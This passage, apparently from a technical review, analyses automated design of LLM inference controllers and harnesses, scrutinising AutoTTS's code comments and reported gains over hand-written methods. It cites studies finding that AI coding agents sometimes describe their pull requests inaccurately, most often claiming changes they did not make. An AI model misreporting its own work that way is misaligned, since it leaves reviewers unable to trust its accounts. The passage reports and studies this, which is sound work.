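- **Priority.** The comments describe "prioritised depth allocation" and sort the active branches so that those with the most work already done come first. An order of priority matters only if a limited budget could run out partway through the list. The code has no such budget, so it advances every active branch each round. Sorting can at most change how a tie in the vote resolves. The real priority comes from the extra intervals for agreeing branches, which don't depend on the order.
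- **The threshold for opening branches.** This is the largest rise in the average at which the controller still opens new branches, and it falls as β increases. According to the comment, this makes opening branches easier at high β. Taken alone, it does the opposite. If the average has risen by 0.02, the controller may open branches at β = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.025, but not at β = 1, where it is 0.01. Other settings, such as the higher branch limit, outweigh this.
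- **The smoothing factor.** One comment has α rising with β. Further down, the designer works through the formula again, notices that this would have the wrong effect and reverses it. The code uses the corrected version, but the earlier comment is still there.
- **The window.** According to its comment, a longer window makes the average slower to change. The window is used only to calculate the trend, and the speed of the average depends entirely on α.
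- **The trend at stopping.** Both the code's log messages and the published description require a trend that is not negative. The code allows a small fall.

The execution trace has a similar error. It records how many intervals the controller scheduled in each round, including those it skipped because a branch had finished. This could mislead the designer in the next round of a search.

None of these errors stops the program from running, and an evaluation that only measures accuracy and tokens gives the designer little reason to fix them. The double update, for example, roughly halves the delay before stopping, and the listing doesn't show whether the designer intended that. Removing one of the updates to clean up the code would make the controller stop later and use more tokens.

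### How much of it is new

Zheng, Liu and colleagues write that such coordinated complexity "would be difficult to arrive at through manual intuition alone". Most of the parts closely resemble earlier hand-written work, and the designer received some of them directly, including ASC's confidence function and Parallel-Probe's code for the warm-up and pruning.

Stopping rules based on a moving average also predate the Confidence Momentum Controller. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) periodically measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer, and stops when a moving estimate of the variance becomes small enough. This saved 12 to 22% of tokens on two mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy. *EAT* also corrects for its estimate starting at zero. The controller does not, but adding that correction would not help much, because the controller also averages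 in a zero for every round before the first branch finishes. To avoid those zeros, it would need to start averaging only when it has an answer to count. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which appeared after AutoTTS, smooths its own signals with an α of 0.3, the same value the controller uses at β = 1.

People had also designed procedures that use feedback to choose between width and depth. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) does this in a tree search, where the software uses past scores to estimate whether a new attempt or a refinement of an old one is more promising. AutoTTS cites this work but does not include it as a baseline.

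The combination seems to be new, in particular using the trend in confidence to decide when to open branches and giving extra computation to branches that agree with the finished answers. We don't know how difficult a person would have found it to design, because nobody gave human researchers the same replay environment and 160 minutes. Each rule is easy to understand on its own, and a researcher who knew ASC, Parallel-Probe and *EAT* could plausibly have written something similar. The stronger point in favor of the search is that it combined the rules and tested them for about $40.

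It is also unclear which parts of the controller matter, because the AutoTTS ablations change how the search works but never remove a part of the finished controller. Zheng, Huang and colleagues removed parts of Parallel-Probe on Qwen3-0.6B and found that it used 14.7% more tokens without pruning and 8.6% more without early stopping. Similar tests on the Confidence Momentum Controller would take little compute because they could reuse the stored branches. The most useful tests would be removing the smoothing, advancing all branches at the same speed, and replacing the rule for opening branches with a fixed schedule.

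*Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a hand-written controller that uses several easily inspected signals to decide how many answers to sample. On GSM8K, it reached 81.0% accuracy with an average of 7.86 samples. Always drawing eight samples gave 80.9%, so the controller saved less than 2% of the samples at about the same accuracy.

### What a reviewer can learn from the code

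Because the designer's output is an ordinary program, a reviewer can check it line by line, which also has some value for safety. The reviewer can see that the program contains no stored answers, doesn't treat particular problems specially, and bases its decisions only on answers and completion signals that it has already spent compute to obtain. All of this would be much harder to establish for a neural network trained to do the same job. The reviewer can also work out behavior that the published description omits, such as that the controller opens branches before any have finished.

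The comments are a less reliable guide, although larger studies suggest that agents usually describe their work accurately, at least in broad terms. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code with a written description, in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They flagged 1.7% as having descriptions that fit the changes poorly. Among the 432 partly or wholly misleading descriptions they classified by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions were generally close in meaning to their edits.

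These studies would probably miss the kind of error in the AutoTTS listing. Gong and colleagues' automatic score checks whether a description has a suitable length, mentions the right types of file and matches the type of task. In a validation sample, it caught only about 55% of the descriptions that human readers judged misleading. A comment that discusses the right threshold but gets its direction backwards would pass this kind of check. A reviewer has to put numbers into the formula to find the error.

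Reading the code can't show whether a rule improves accuracy. The extra intervals for agreeing branches could help by finishing good branches sooner, or hurt by making a wrong answer look certain. Only running the controller with and without the rule would show whether it helps.

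## How large the gains are over hand-written procedures

After the search on AIME 2024, Zheng, Liu and colleagues froze the controller and ran it on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 with all four Qwen3 models. Their headline result is that, at β = 0.5, the controller uses 69.5% fewer tokens than SC@64 at about the same average accuracy (45.3% and 45.2%). SC@64 uses the most tokens of any baseline, so almost any procedure that draws fewer branches would use far fewer tokens. A plain vote over 20 branches would also use 69% fewer, probably with some loss of accuracy.

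### Most of the saving was already available

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the two held-out contests, followed by thousands of tokens per question.

| Procedure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 23.5 / 914 | 34.3 / 1,094 | 60.1 / 1,128 | 62.8 / 1,196 | 45.2 / 1,083 |
| ASC | 23.5 / 617 | 34.3 / 594 | 60.2 / 333 | 62.8 / 486 | 45.2 / 507 |
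| ESC | 23.5 / 896 | 34.3 / 964 | 60.1 / 892 | 62.8 / 928 | 45.2 / 920 |
| Parallel-Probe | 24.1 / 716 | 33.7 / 818 | 60.4 / 839 | 62.0 / 872 | 45.0 / 811 |
| AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | 21.8 / 254 | 38.6 / 344 | 59.8 / 349 | 61.1 / 379 | 45.3 / 331 |
| AutoTTS, β = 1 | 24.6 / 481 | 40.6 / 646 | 60.5 / 649 | 62.7 / 711 | 47.1 / 622 |

ASC matches the accuracy of SC@64 with 507,000 tokens, so it already achieves about three quarters of the saving that AutoTTS achieves at β = 0.5. AutoTTS uses 35% fewer tokens than ASC when tokens from all models count equally. Weighting tokens by model size reduces this saving to 22%, because AutoTTS saves most on the two small models.

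At β = 1, the controller is 1.9 points more accurate than ASC and uses 23% more tokens. Linear interpolation between the two AutoTTS settings gives an accuracy of about 46.4% at ASC's token use, 1.2 points above ASC. On average, the search found a better procedure than the best hand-written one on this measure, but by much less than the headline suggests.

The result also depends on the target model:

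- **0.6B:** AutoTTS at β = 1 beats ASC by 1.1 points with 22% fewer tokens.
- **1.7B:** AutoTTS at β = 0.5 beats ASC by 4.3 points with 42% fewer tokens.
- **4B:** ASC beats the β = 0.5 setting on both accuracy and tokens. Moving to β = 1 gains a quarter of a point over ASC for nearly twice the tokens.
- **8B:** ASC matches the β = 1 setting with 32% fewer tokens.

The token counts may explain this. Across the twelve combinations of model and contest, ASC uses between 20% and 80% of the tokens that SC@64 uses, depending on how much the model's answers agree. The controller at β = 1 has more rules than ASC but adapts its total token use less, always staying between 48% and 60%. This fits the earlier observation that it tends to open most of the branches it is allowed. The controller therefore uses fewer tokens than ASC when answers disagree and more when they agree.

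If a model is already fairly good at a task, ASC would probably be about as token-efficient as AutoTTS, and it takes only a few lines of code. AutoTTS could still finish sooner because it advances many branches together.

ASC might also do better with tuning. In their plots of accuracy against tokens, Zheng, Liu and colleagues vary the budget of the hand-written procedures only by changing the number of branches. ASC's confidence threshold is a more natural setting to change. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.93 would let ASC stop after three matching answers instead of four.

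### One model accounts for most of the accuracy gain

At β = 1, the controller gains 6.3 points over SC@64 on the 1.7B model, 1.1 on the 0.6B model and 0.4 on the 4B model, and loses 0.1 on the 8B model. The 1.7B model therefore accounts for more than 80% of the average gain. (The published table lists SC@64's held-out average on the 0.6B model as 23.2%, which would make the gain there 1.4 points, but the two contest scores, 28.9% and 18.1%, average 23.5%.)

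Without that model, AutoTTS at β = 1 averages 49.2%, compared with 48.8% for ASC, and uses 28% more tokens. At β = 0.5 it uses 32% fewer tokens than ASC but averages 47.5%, which is 1.3 points lower. The headline claim of equal accuracy holds only because a large gain on one model offsets losses on the other three.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues also write that the controller beats every hand-written baseline on average for three of the four models. This is true at β = 1, but on the 4B model the margin over Parallel-Probe is 0.05 points.

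### Another model and another subject

Two further tests check whether the controller works outside the main setting. The first keeps HMMT 2025 but changes the target model to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The second keeps Qwen3-1.7B but changes the task to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Procedure | Llama-8B, HMMT 2025: accuracy (%) | Tokens | Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA-Diamond: accuracy (%) | Tokens |
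|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC@64 | 26.7 | 985,700 | 41.3 | 510,000 |
| ASC | 26.5 | 582,700 | 41.0 | 186,300 |
| ESC | 26.7 | 952,100 | 41.3 | 391,600 |
| AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | 26.3 | 279,000 | 41.6 | 151,000 |
| AutoTTS, β = 1 | 27.2 | 533,900 | 41.6 | 270,100 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much. The largest lead over ASC on HMMT, 0.7 points, is a fifth of one problem. The token savings are more convincing. At β = 0.5, the controller uses 52% fewer tokens than ASC with the Llama model and 19% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, at about the same accuracy. This is decent evidence that the rules are not specific to Qwen models or to mathematics, although neither test changes both the model family and the subject, and neither includes Parallel-Probe.

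The large accuracy gain on Qwen3-1.7B does not appear on every task. On GPQA-Diamond, the model gains 0.3 points over SC@64.

### Why the 1.7B model might gain so much

The controller differs from ASC and Parallel-Probe in favoring branches that finish early or agree with the leader. Stopping early cannot explain the gain alone, because ASC also stops early and scores the same as SC@64 on both held-out contests with the 1.7B model. Dropping branches that disagree is not enough either, because Parallel-Probe does that and scores slightly lower.

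One hypothesis is that branches that finish early are more often right. *Slim-SC* (2025) describes an AIME problem with 64 branches where a short branch can reach the correct answer while wrong branches run up to six times as long. A plain vote counts those wrong branches, so it can't be taken until they finish.

Hassid and colleagues provide the main support. Besides the very large DeepSeek model described earlier, they tested three models with 32 to 49 billion parameters. Averaged over the same three contests, the shortest of 20 branches beat a random one by 15.7 points on a Nemotron model, 4.5 on a distilled DeepSeek model and 2.2 on QwQ-32B. The effect varies in size, and all of these models have far more than 1.7 billion parameters. With larger samples, ordinary voting did better than taking the single shortest branch on three of the four models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) likewise found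 that on AIME 2024 the shortest answer beat the longest for most models, but majority voting generally did best.

Evidence on small Qwen3 models is more mixed. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared answer length with accuracy for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models on easier mathematics. Length mattered mainly on questions that a model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. On these, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and much shorter answers were less accurate. The very first branches to finish may therefore not be the best.

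Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied Qwen3-8B on AIME, with 100 branches for each of 60 problems. Keeping only branches of at most 12,000 words raised accuracy from 73.2% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 64.5% to 71.7% on AIME 2025. With a limit of 8,000 words, accuracy fell to 71.9% and 54.4%. These figures pool all the problems, so they partly reflect which problems produce short answers.

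Answer length predicts accuracy much less well for some models than for others. When *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers into ten groups by length, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 84.4% in that group, a few points below its peak.

The hypothesis doesn't easily explain why the 1.7B model in particular should benefit. Moderate length limits helped Qwen3-8B on both AIME contests, yet the controller gains nothing on that model's held-out average. The 1.7B model itself scores 2.1 points below SC@64 on AIME 2024. Early finishing may contribute to the gain, but the particular problems in the two held-out contests probably matter too. Comparing the accuracy of the first five stored branches to finish with that of the rest, for each problem and model, would test the hypothesis directly and take almost no extra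 compute.

### Sixty problems

The 64 draws of branches behind each score do not make up for the small number of problems. To see why, suppose two procedures run on n problems with R draws each, and their true difference in accuracy varies from problem to problem. If the draws were independent, the variance of the measured average difference would be

(variance between problems) / n + (variance between draws) / (n × R)

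Increasing R shrinks only the second term. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's data, with 3,000 answers per contest, random sampling shifts Qwen3-8B's accuracy by less than a point, but the model's scores on the two AIME contests differ by 8.7 points because the problems differ.

The first term depends on how the gain is spread across problems. On AIME 2025, the controller at β = 1 gains 4.6 points on the 1.7B model, or 1.4 problems out of 30. If every problem improved by 4.6 points, the result would be very reliable. If one problem went from always wrong to always right, a second improved by 38 points and nothing else changed, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance. The published tables give only averages, so they do not distinguish these cases.

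The scores by contest suggest that the size of the gain depends a lot on the particular problems. This table shows how many points the controller gains over SC@64 at β = 1.

| Target model | AIME 2024 (search) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| 1.7B | −2.1 | +4.6 | +7.9 |
| 4B | +3.5 | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| 8B | +5.4 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

For all four models, the designed procedures beat the hand-written ones on one year of AIME and did worse on the other. Choosing procedures by their scores on the search set may explain part of this for the larger models, but it cannot explain why the smaller ones did better on the held-out year.

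The eight held-out differences average 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 4.6 if they are treated as independent. The true uncertainty may be larger because the four models answer the same 60 problems. An improvement in average accuracy is more likely than not, but these results do not establish one. The token savings over SC@64 are much more certain because they are large in every combination.

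The plotted curves give a more favorable impression than the full results. On their project page, Zheng, Liu and colleagues plot one held-out contest per model, AIME 2025 for the two smaller models and HMMT 2025 for the two larger ones. The controller at β = 1 scores below SC@64 in three of the eight held-out model-contest combinations, and none of those three appears in the plots.

No independent group appears to have reproduced the results. Wang, Liu and colleagues use the AutoTTS controller as a baseline, but they score it on a different measure, and Tong Zheng is a lead author of both studies. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses small Qwen3 models, but its 18 baselines do not include AutoTTS. A reproduction would be most informative if it used more problems rather than more draws. With 300 problems and the same spread of differences, the standard error in the example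 above would fall from 3.5 points to 1.1.

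## Searching over whole programs

A more open form of search than AutoTTS lets the designer rewrite the whole harness, including the prompts, the retrieved documents and the order of the steps. Replay can't test such changes, so every candidate has to run live.

### From single functions to whole workflows

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is an early example of program search with language models. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues paired a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores whatever the model writes. The model rewrote one function inside a fixed program, and the search built on the versions that scored well. FunSearch worked on mathematical problems, so it had no target model.

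*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) applied program search to systems built around a language model. In this method, usually called ADAS, each candidate is a Python function that receives a task and returns an answer, and it can call the target model any number of times with any prompts. GPT-4 was the designer and GPT-3.5 the target model. The search starts from an archive of hand-written designs such as self-consistency. In each of 25 or 30 rounds, the designer reads the archive, describes a new idea, writes the code and checks twice that the idea is new. If the program crashes, the designer has up to five attempts to repair it. The archive then stores the code with its score on a set of validation questions. Apart from error messages, this score is the only feedback, so the designer doesn't learn which questions a candidate got wrong. Hu and colleagues list access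 to detailed logs as future work.

The best agent from the search scored 53.4% on held-out mathematics questions in several languages, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-written agent. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%, each with a margin of error of about three points, so the search may not have helped there.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the candidates more structure and the designer more feedback. Each candidate is a workflow, a set of model calls joined by code that can include conditions and loops. The search varies the prompts and the code but not the model or the temperature. The designer can also use ready-made building blocks, such as taking a vote, revising an answer or running tests.

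AFlow keeps its workflows in a tree, where each child is a modified version of its parent. In each of up to 20 rounds, the software picks a workflow to modify from the top scorers and the blank starting template. It picks workflow i with probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where n is the number of workflows to choose from, sᵢ is a workflow's score, s_max is the best score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. If scores are percentages and three workflows have 90, 85 and 80, the probabilities are 76%, 16% and 8%. The search mostly builds on the leader but sometimes returns to the others, in case the leader is a dead end.

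The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then makes one change, such as adding a building block or editing a prompt. The software runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and records whether the change helped. When the search returns to the same parent workflow, the designer receives the earlier changes, their effects, and logs of the model's answers beside the expected ones. In a search on grade-school word problems, one failed change added a step that rephrased each problem and overemphasized discounts.

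With GPT-4o-mini as the target model, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 76.0% for self-consistency with five answers and 72.8% for a single call. The published improvement of 5.7% over hand-written methods is relative, and the absolute difference is 4.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also ran ADAS, which averaged 67.2%, so a search can produce worse results than a single call. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search, slightly more than the published figure for AutoTTS.

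In 2025, Google DeepMind extended FunSearch from single functions to whole codebases with AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe as an evolutionary coding agent. It keeps a population of programs, has language models modify the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Gemini Flash provides a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro provides depth. The population can fill up with near-copies of one good program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists two remedies, which are dividing the population into islands that evolve separately and using MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, for example in each range of length and complexity. AlphaEvolve mainly searches for algorithms and mathematical constructions, but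 researchers have also used an open-source version, OpenEvolve, to search for harnesses.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) returns to a narrower search space, changing only prompts, but uses richer feedback. It runs a system on a few questions and gives a language model the current prompt, the execution trace and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error. The language model works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same questions, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to its pool of candidates.

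GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next only from those that have the best score on at least one validation question, and favors those that are best on many. A prompt that alone solves one unusual question can therefore still be chosen, even if its average score is poor. Over six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs.

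*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes ADAS and similar systems as a loop that selects part of the archive as context, samples a new candidate, evaluates it and adds it to the archive. The systems differ a lot in what the designer can read at the first step, and Meta-Harness changes that step the most.

### Meta-Harness

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods compress feedback too much. A harness may store the wrong thing early in a task and fail many steps later, and a score or a short summary won't show the connection. They estimate that one evaluation generated at most 26,000 tokens of context in earlier methods, compared with up to 10 million in their own largest setting.

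The objective is to find the harness H with the highest expected reward,

H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)]

where x is a task drawn from the distribution of interest, τ is the record of running the fixed target model inside H on that task, and r is the score. Unlike the AutoTTS objective, this has no charge for computation. When cost matters, the search keeps every harness on the frontier between accuracy and cost, and the user chooses among them.

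The outer loop is short:

```
for each starting harness:
    evaluate it on the search set
    save its code, scores and traces in a folder
repeat for N rounds:
    the designer looks through the folders
    the designer writes k new harnesses
    for each new harness that passes a quick test:
        evaluate it on the search set
        save its code, scores and traces in a new folder
return the harnesses on the frontier
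```

The designer is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The complete history is far too long to read at once, so the designer uses ordinary commands to search for and open relevant files. In a search on terminal tasks, it read a median of 82 files per round, of which 41% were source code and 40% were execution traces. It can build on any earlier harness. A separate program scores the harnesses, and the designer never receives test results.

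Lee and colleagues say a typical search evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. They found that rewriting the designer's instructions affected the quality of a search more than changing the number of rounds or candidates. They recommend running a few short trial searches to debug the instructions, so the method still requires a good deal of human work.

### Text classification and the value of traces

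In the first experiment, GPT-OSS-120B received labeled examples one at a time and then labeled new cases. The harness determined what to store and which examples to show the model. Across three datasets, the model predicted criminal charges from case descriptions (215 possible labels), diseases from symptoms (22) and the ingredients of chemical reactions (180). The search produced 40 candidates over 20 rounds, and the test questions were separate from those used in the search.

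The selected harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness. It also used less than a quarter as much added context as ACE. Most of the gain came from the legal dataset, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.8% on diseases and fell from 16% to 14% on chemistry. ACE is not a very demanding baseline here, because putting all the examples in the prompt scored 40.8%.

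The winning harness lists every valid label, shows the most relevant stored example for each one, and adds pairs of similar cases that have different labels. The list is obviously helpful when there are 215 criminal charges to choose from. The harness averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that were not part of the search, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

Lee and colleagues repeated the search with less feedback to find out which feedback matters. They also ran other search methods with the same designer model and number of evaluations. The table gives the candidates' accuracy on the search set, in percent.

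| Search | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Meta-Harness, scores and code only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Meta-Harness, scores, code and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Independent attempts, no search | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |

Full traces raised the median by 15 points, while summaries written by a language model added almost nothing. The best candidate from independent attempts, in which the designer was asked for many separate improvements to the starting harness without feedback, beat the best from GEPA, OpenEvolve and both reduced versions of Meta-Harness. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *BayesFlow* that ADAS, AFlow and similar methods often do no better than random sampling.

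Later candidates in a search build on earlier ones, so the 40 candidates are not independent. One good early idea can raise the median of the whole search, and each row appears to come from a single search. The comparison also equalizes the number of evaluations but not how much the designer reads. Even so, a 15-point difference is hard to explain by luck alone.

Traces mattered much less in AutoTTS, where removing them lowered the score by at most 2.4 points. A likely reason is that an AutoTTS trace contains only answers and counts, whereas a harness trace contains the prompts, tool calls and full outputs, which often show directly what went wrong.

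### Olympiad problems

In the second experiment, the harness decides which worked solutions to similar problems to retrieve for the target model from a collection of about 535,000. Lee and colleagues searched for 40 rounds on 250 olympiad problems, producing 109 candidate harnesses, and chose one based on its score with GPT-OSS-20B. They then tested it on 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, after removing matching problems from the collection.

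Average accuracy over five models rose by 4.7 points, from 34.1% without retrieval to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues call all five models held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness. Without that model, the average gain is about 5.1 points.

More of the gain comes from retrieval itself than from the search over programs. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, reached 37.5%. Retrieving five solutions by similarity of meaning reached 38.1%, 0.7 points below the discovered harness. On 200 problems, that gap is one to two problems per model. The harness was more consistent, since it helped all five models while retrieval by meaning slightly hurt two.

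The discovered program uses keywords to sort problems into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and retrieves differently for each. For combinatorics, it fetches 20 candidates, removes near-duplicates and keeps three, taking difficulty into account. For geometry, it takes the two closest matches as they are and adds one hard reference problem. The designer built this program by merging two earlier ones, each better at one subject.

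### Terminal tasks, without a held-out set

TerminalBench-2 has 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. The search and the final test both used this benchmark, so the scores don't measure how well the harness would do on new tasks. Lee and colleagues say that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune their harnesses on it repeatedly. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, which rules out the crudest kind of overfitting.

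With Claude Opus 4.6, the discovered harness completed 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-written harness it builds on. Another hand-written harness, ForgeCode, scores 81.8% on the public leaderboard, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its published code. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the discovered harness completed 37.6% of the tasks and the best hand-written one 35.5%. Each task counts for 1.1 percentage points, so the discovered harness's lead in both comparisons is about two tasks or fewer.

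The main change is about 80 lines of code. Before the agent starts, the harness collects the contents of the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory, and adds them to the prompt. The agent would otherwise spend two to four turns finding this out.

The designer's notes show how it arrived at this. Its first two candidates fixed plausible bugs but also told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%, below the starting harness's 64.4%. In round three, the designer concluded that the clean-up instruction was making the agent delete things it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept two of the fixes and got 63.3%. After three more failures, it decided to leave the existing code alone and only add information, which gave the best result up to that point.

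Lee and colleagues present this as causal reasoning about earlier failures. The diagnosis is plausible, and traces could support it, but the scores alone are weak evidence. All four scores match whole numbers of successes out of 90. If each harness had 90 runs, the first two candidates had only five and six fewer successes than the starting harness. If those runs were independent, the difference between two scores near 60% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Using the same tasks reduces the error somewhat, but the designer may still have been explaining noise. The starting score of 64.4% matches neither model's leaderboard score for Terminus-KIRA (74.7% and 33.7%), so the search may have used only some of the tasks, for example 30 tasks run three times each.

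### Five actions or a whole program

An open program can express almost everything an AutoTTS controller can, provided the software running the model lets the program pause and probe branches. ADAS and AFlow both arrived at forms of voting over several answers. But an AutoTTS controller cannot add a list of criminal charges or a worked solution to the prompt. On the legal dataset, GPT-OSS-120B scored 7% without examples and 45% with the discovered harness. Voting over answers from a model that is right 7% of the time would be very unlikely to get close to 45%.

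Searching over whole programs requires running each candidate live. If each of the 109 candidates in the olympiad experiment answered all 250 search problems once, the search used about 27,000 live answers. (An appendix gives the search set as 88 problems, which would make the total about 9,600.) The AutoTTS store for AIME 2024 holds 15,360 branches, so the initial amount of generation is of a similar order, but a second harness search has to generate everything again. Scores are also noisier when candidates don't share a pool of branches. AFlow runs each candidate five times, which reduces this noise but multiplies the computation.

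The two kinds of search also fail differently. A controller limited to five actions can stop too early or drop the right branch. In an open program, one sentence in a prompt can affect every later step, as the clean-up instruction may have done. Candidate programs can also crash, or contain rules that fit only the search questions. A reviewer can often find such rules by reading the code, but a harness is 100 to 1,000 lines long. The larger space also doesn't guarantee a gain. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) ran Meta-Harness on four code-writing benchmarks. It finished below the starting prompt on two of them, and one of those two searches took about 24 hours.

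## Reusing discoveries for new tasks, users and questions

Each search described so far solves one problem. The next one begins with much the same hand-written examples and repeats much of the trial and error. Strategist, published in November 2026, stores past procedures in a library for use on new tasks. PersonTTS, from October, reuses controllers across users with different limits on accuracy, time and cost. ODSA, also from November, has a model choose each step while it answers a question, instead of running a search.

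### A shared library of procedures

Strategist, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, uses GPT-6 to design inference procedures for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with reasoning switched on or off. Its library stores each procedure as a blueprint, a program without its task-specific prompts. All blueprints have the same interface, so a new one can call any older one as a component.

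A search lasts ten rounds, each with four steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The designer writes two queries. One describes the task and returns five blueprints with notes on their past performance. The other deliberately drifts away from the task and returns five more as inspiration.
2. **Propose.** The designer writes five candidates. At least one must be new, one must build on an existing blueprint, and one must reuse a blueprint with new prompts.
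3. **Evaluate.** The software runs each candidate on three sets of up to 100 questions. The designer gets full traces from the first set and only overall scores from the second. The third stays hidden from it and helps to pick the winner.
4. **Accumulate.** All the new blueprints go into the library, including the unsuccessful ones, with their accuracy, cost and notes on when they work.

In the procedure chosen for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the 0.6B model first decides whether a short program could compute the answer. If so, an agent using the 4B model writes and runs one. Otherwise, the 4B model answers several times and the procedure takes a vote. The procedure scored 85.0%, one point below the best hand-written method, at 55% of the cost.

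Lu, Xu and colleagues ran 18 hand-written methods in six model settings and used the most accurate combination on the first set of questions as the baseline. By their criterion, Strategist wins on a benchmark if it is more than 2 points more accurate or more than 2% cheaper, and not worse by that margin on the other measure. It won on 24 of 30 benchmarks. Average test accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 74.0% for the baselines, at 39% lower cost. (Its lead was larger on the questions used for selection, so only the test scores give a fair comparison.)

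Most of these wins came from lower cost. Accuracy rose by more than 2 points in only seven of the 24, and fell slightly in another seven. The baseline is chosen for accuracy alone, which makes such wins easier because it can be an expensive method even when a much cheaper one is nearly as accurate. Some of the winning procedures are simple hand-written methods that the search found to be cheaper. Strategist can also mix models within a procedure, which the baselines can't. A tougher baseline would be the cheapest hand-written combination within 2 points of the most accurate one.

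The search is expensive because it runs candidates about 20,000 times per benchmark, counting each question as a separate run. If a run costs as much on average as the final procedure, a 39% saving covers the cost of the search only after about 31,000 more questions.

Reusing procedures from the library can avoid most of this cost. For ten new benchmarks, the designer retrieved five of the final procedures from the earlier searches, wrote new prompts for them and picked one after testing each on up to 300 questions. This takes less than a tenth as many runs as a full search. Strategist averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the baselines, and beat them on six of the ten benchmarks. Three benchmarks account for three quarters of the accuracy gain, and on those the retrieved procedure cost between 1.9 and 32 times as much as a very cheap baseline. On the other seven, accuracy rose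 by 1.3 points on average and total cost fell by 36%, about the same saving as a full search achieved on the original benchmarks.

An ablation on ten of the original benchmarks suggests that the library is essential. Strategist averaged 78.7% with the library and 65.4% without it. Five other search methods, including AFlow and ADAS, averaged between 64.2% and 67.3% with the same designer and target models. The hand-written baselines average 78.2% on these benchmarks, so the searches without a library fell well short of them.

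The ablation is hard to interpret because the library also contains hand-written methods. Disabling it removes tested human code along with the discoveries from earlier searches. The BBH procedure calls two of the hand-written methods, the tool-using agent and the vote, and BBH has the largest fall, from 85.0% to 31.0%. A search with only the hand-written methods in its library would show how much the accumulated discoveries add.

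### What carries over to other models and tasks

Lu, Xu and colleagues also ran ten of the discovered procedures on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without changing the code or prompts. The procedures beat the baselines on seven benchmarks with GPT-5, where total cost fell by 35%, and on eight with Gemini, where it fell by 40%. The margin on GPT-5 is partly due to malformed answers from two kinds of hand-written baseline, self-refinement and multi-agent debate.

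The scores suggest the problem is wider. On 2WikiMQA, which asks multi-step questions about Wikipedia articles, the baseline scored 72.5% with the small Qwen3 models but 29.5% with GPT-5 and 21.5% with Gemini. Much stronger models should not do so much worse if the procedure were working. Some discovered procedures may have similar trouble. On MinervaMath, a set of advanced quantitative problems, the discovered procedure scored 38.5% with Qwen3 and about 24% with each of the newer models. The discovered procedures usually run on a new model, but a single plain call to that model would be a better baseline for measuring how much they help.

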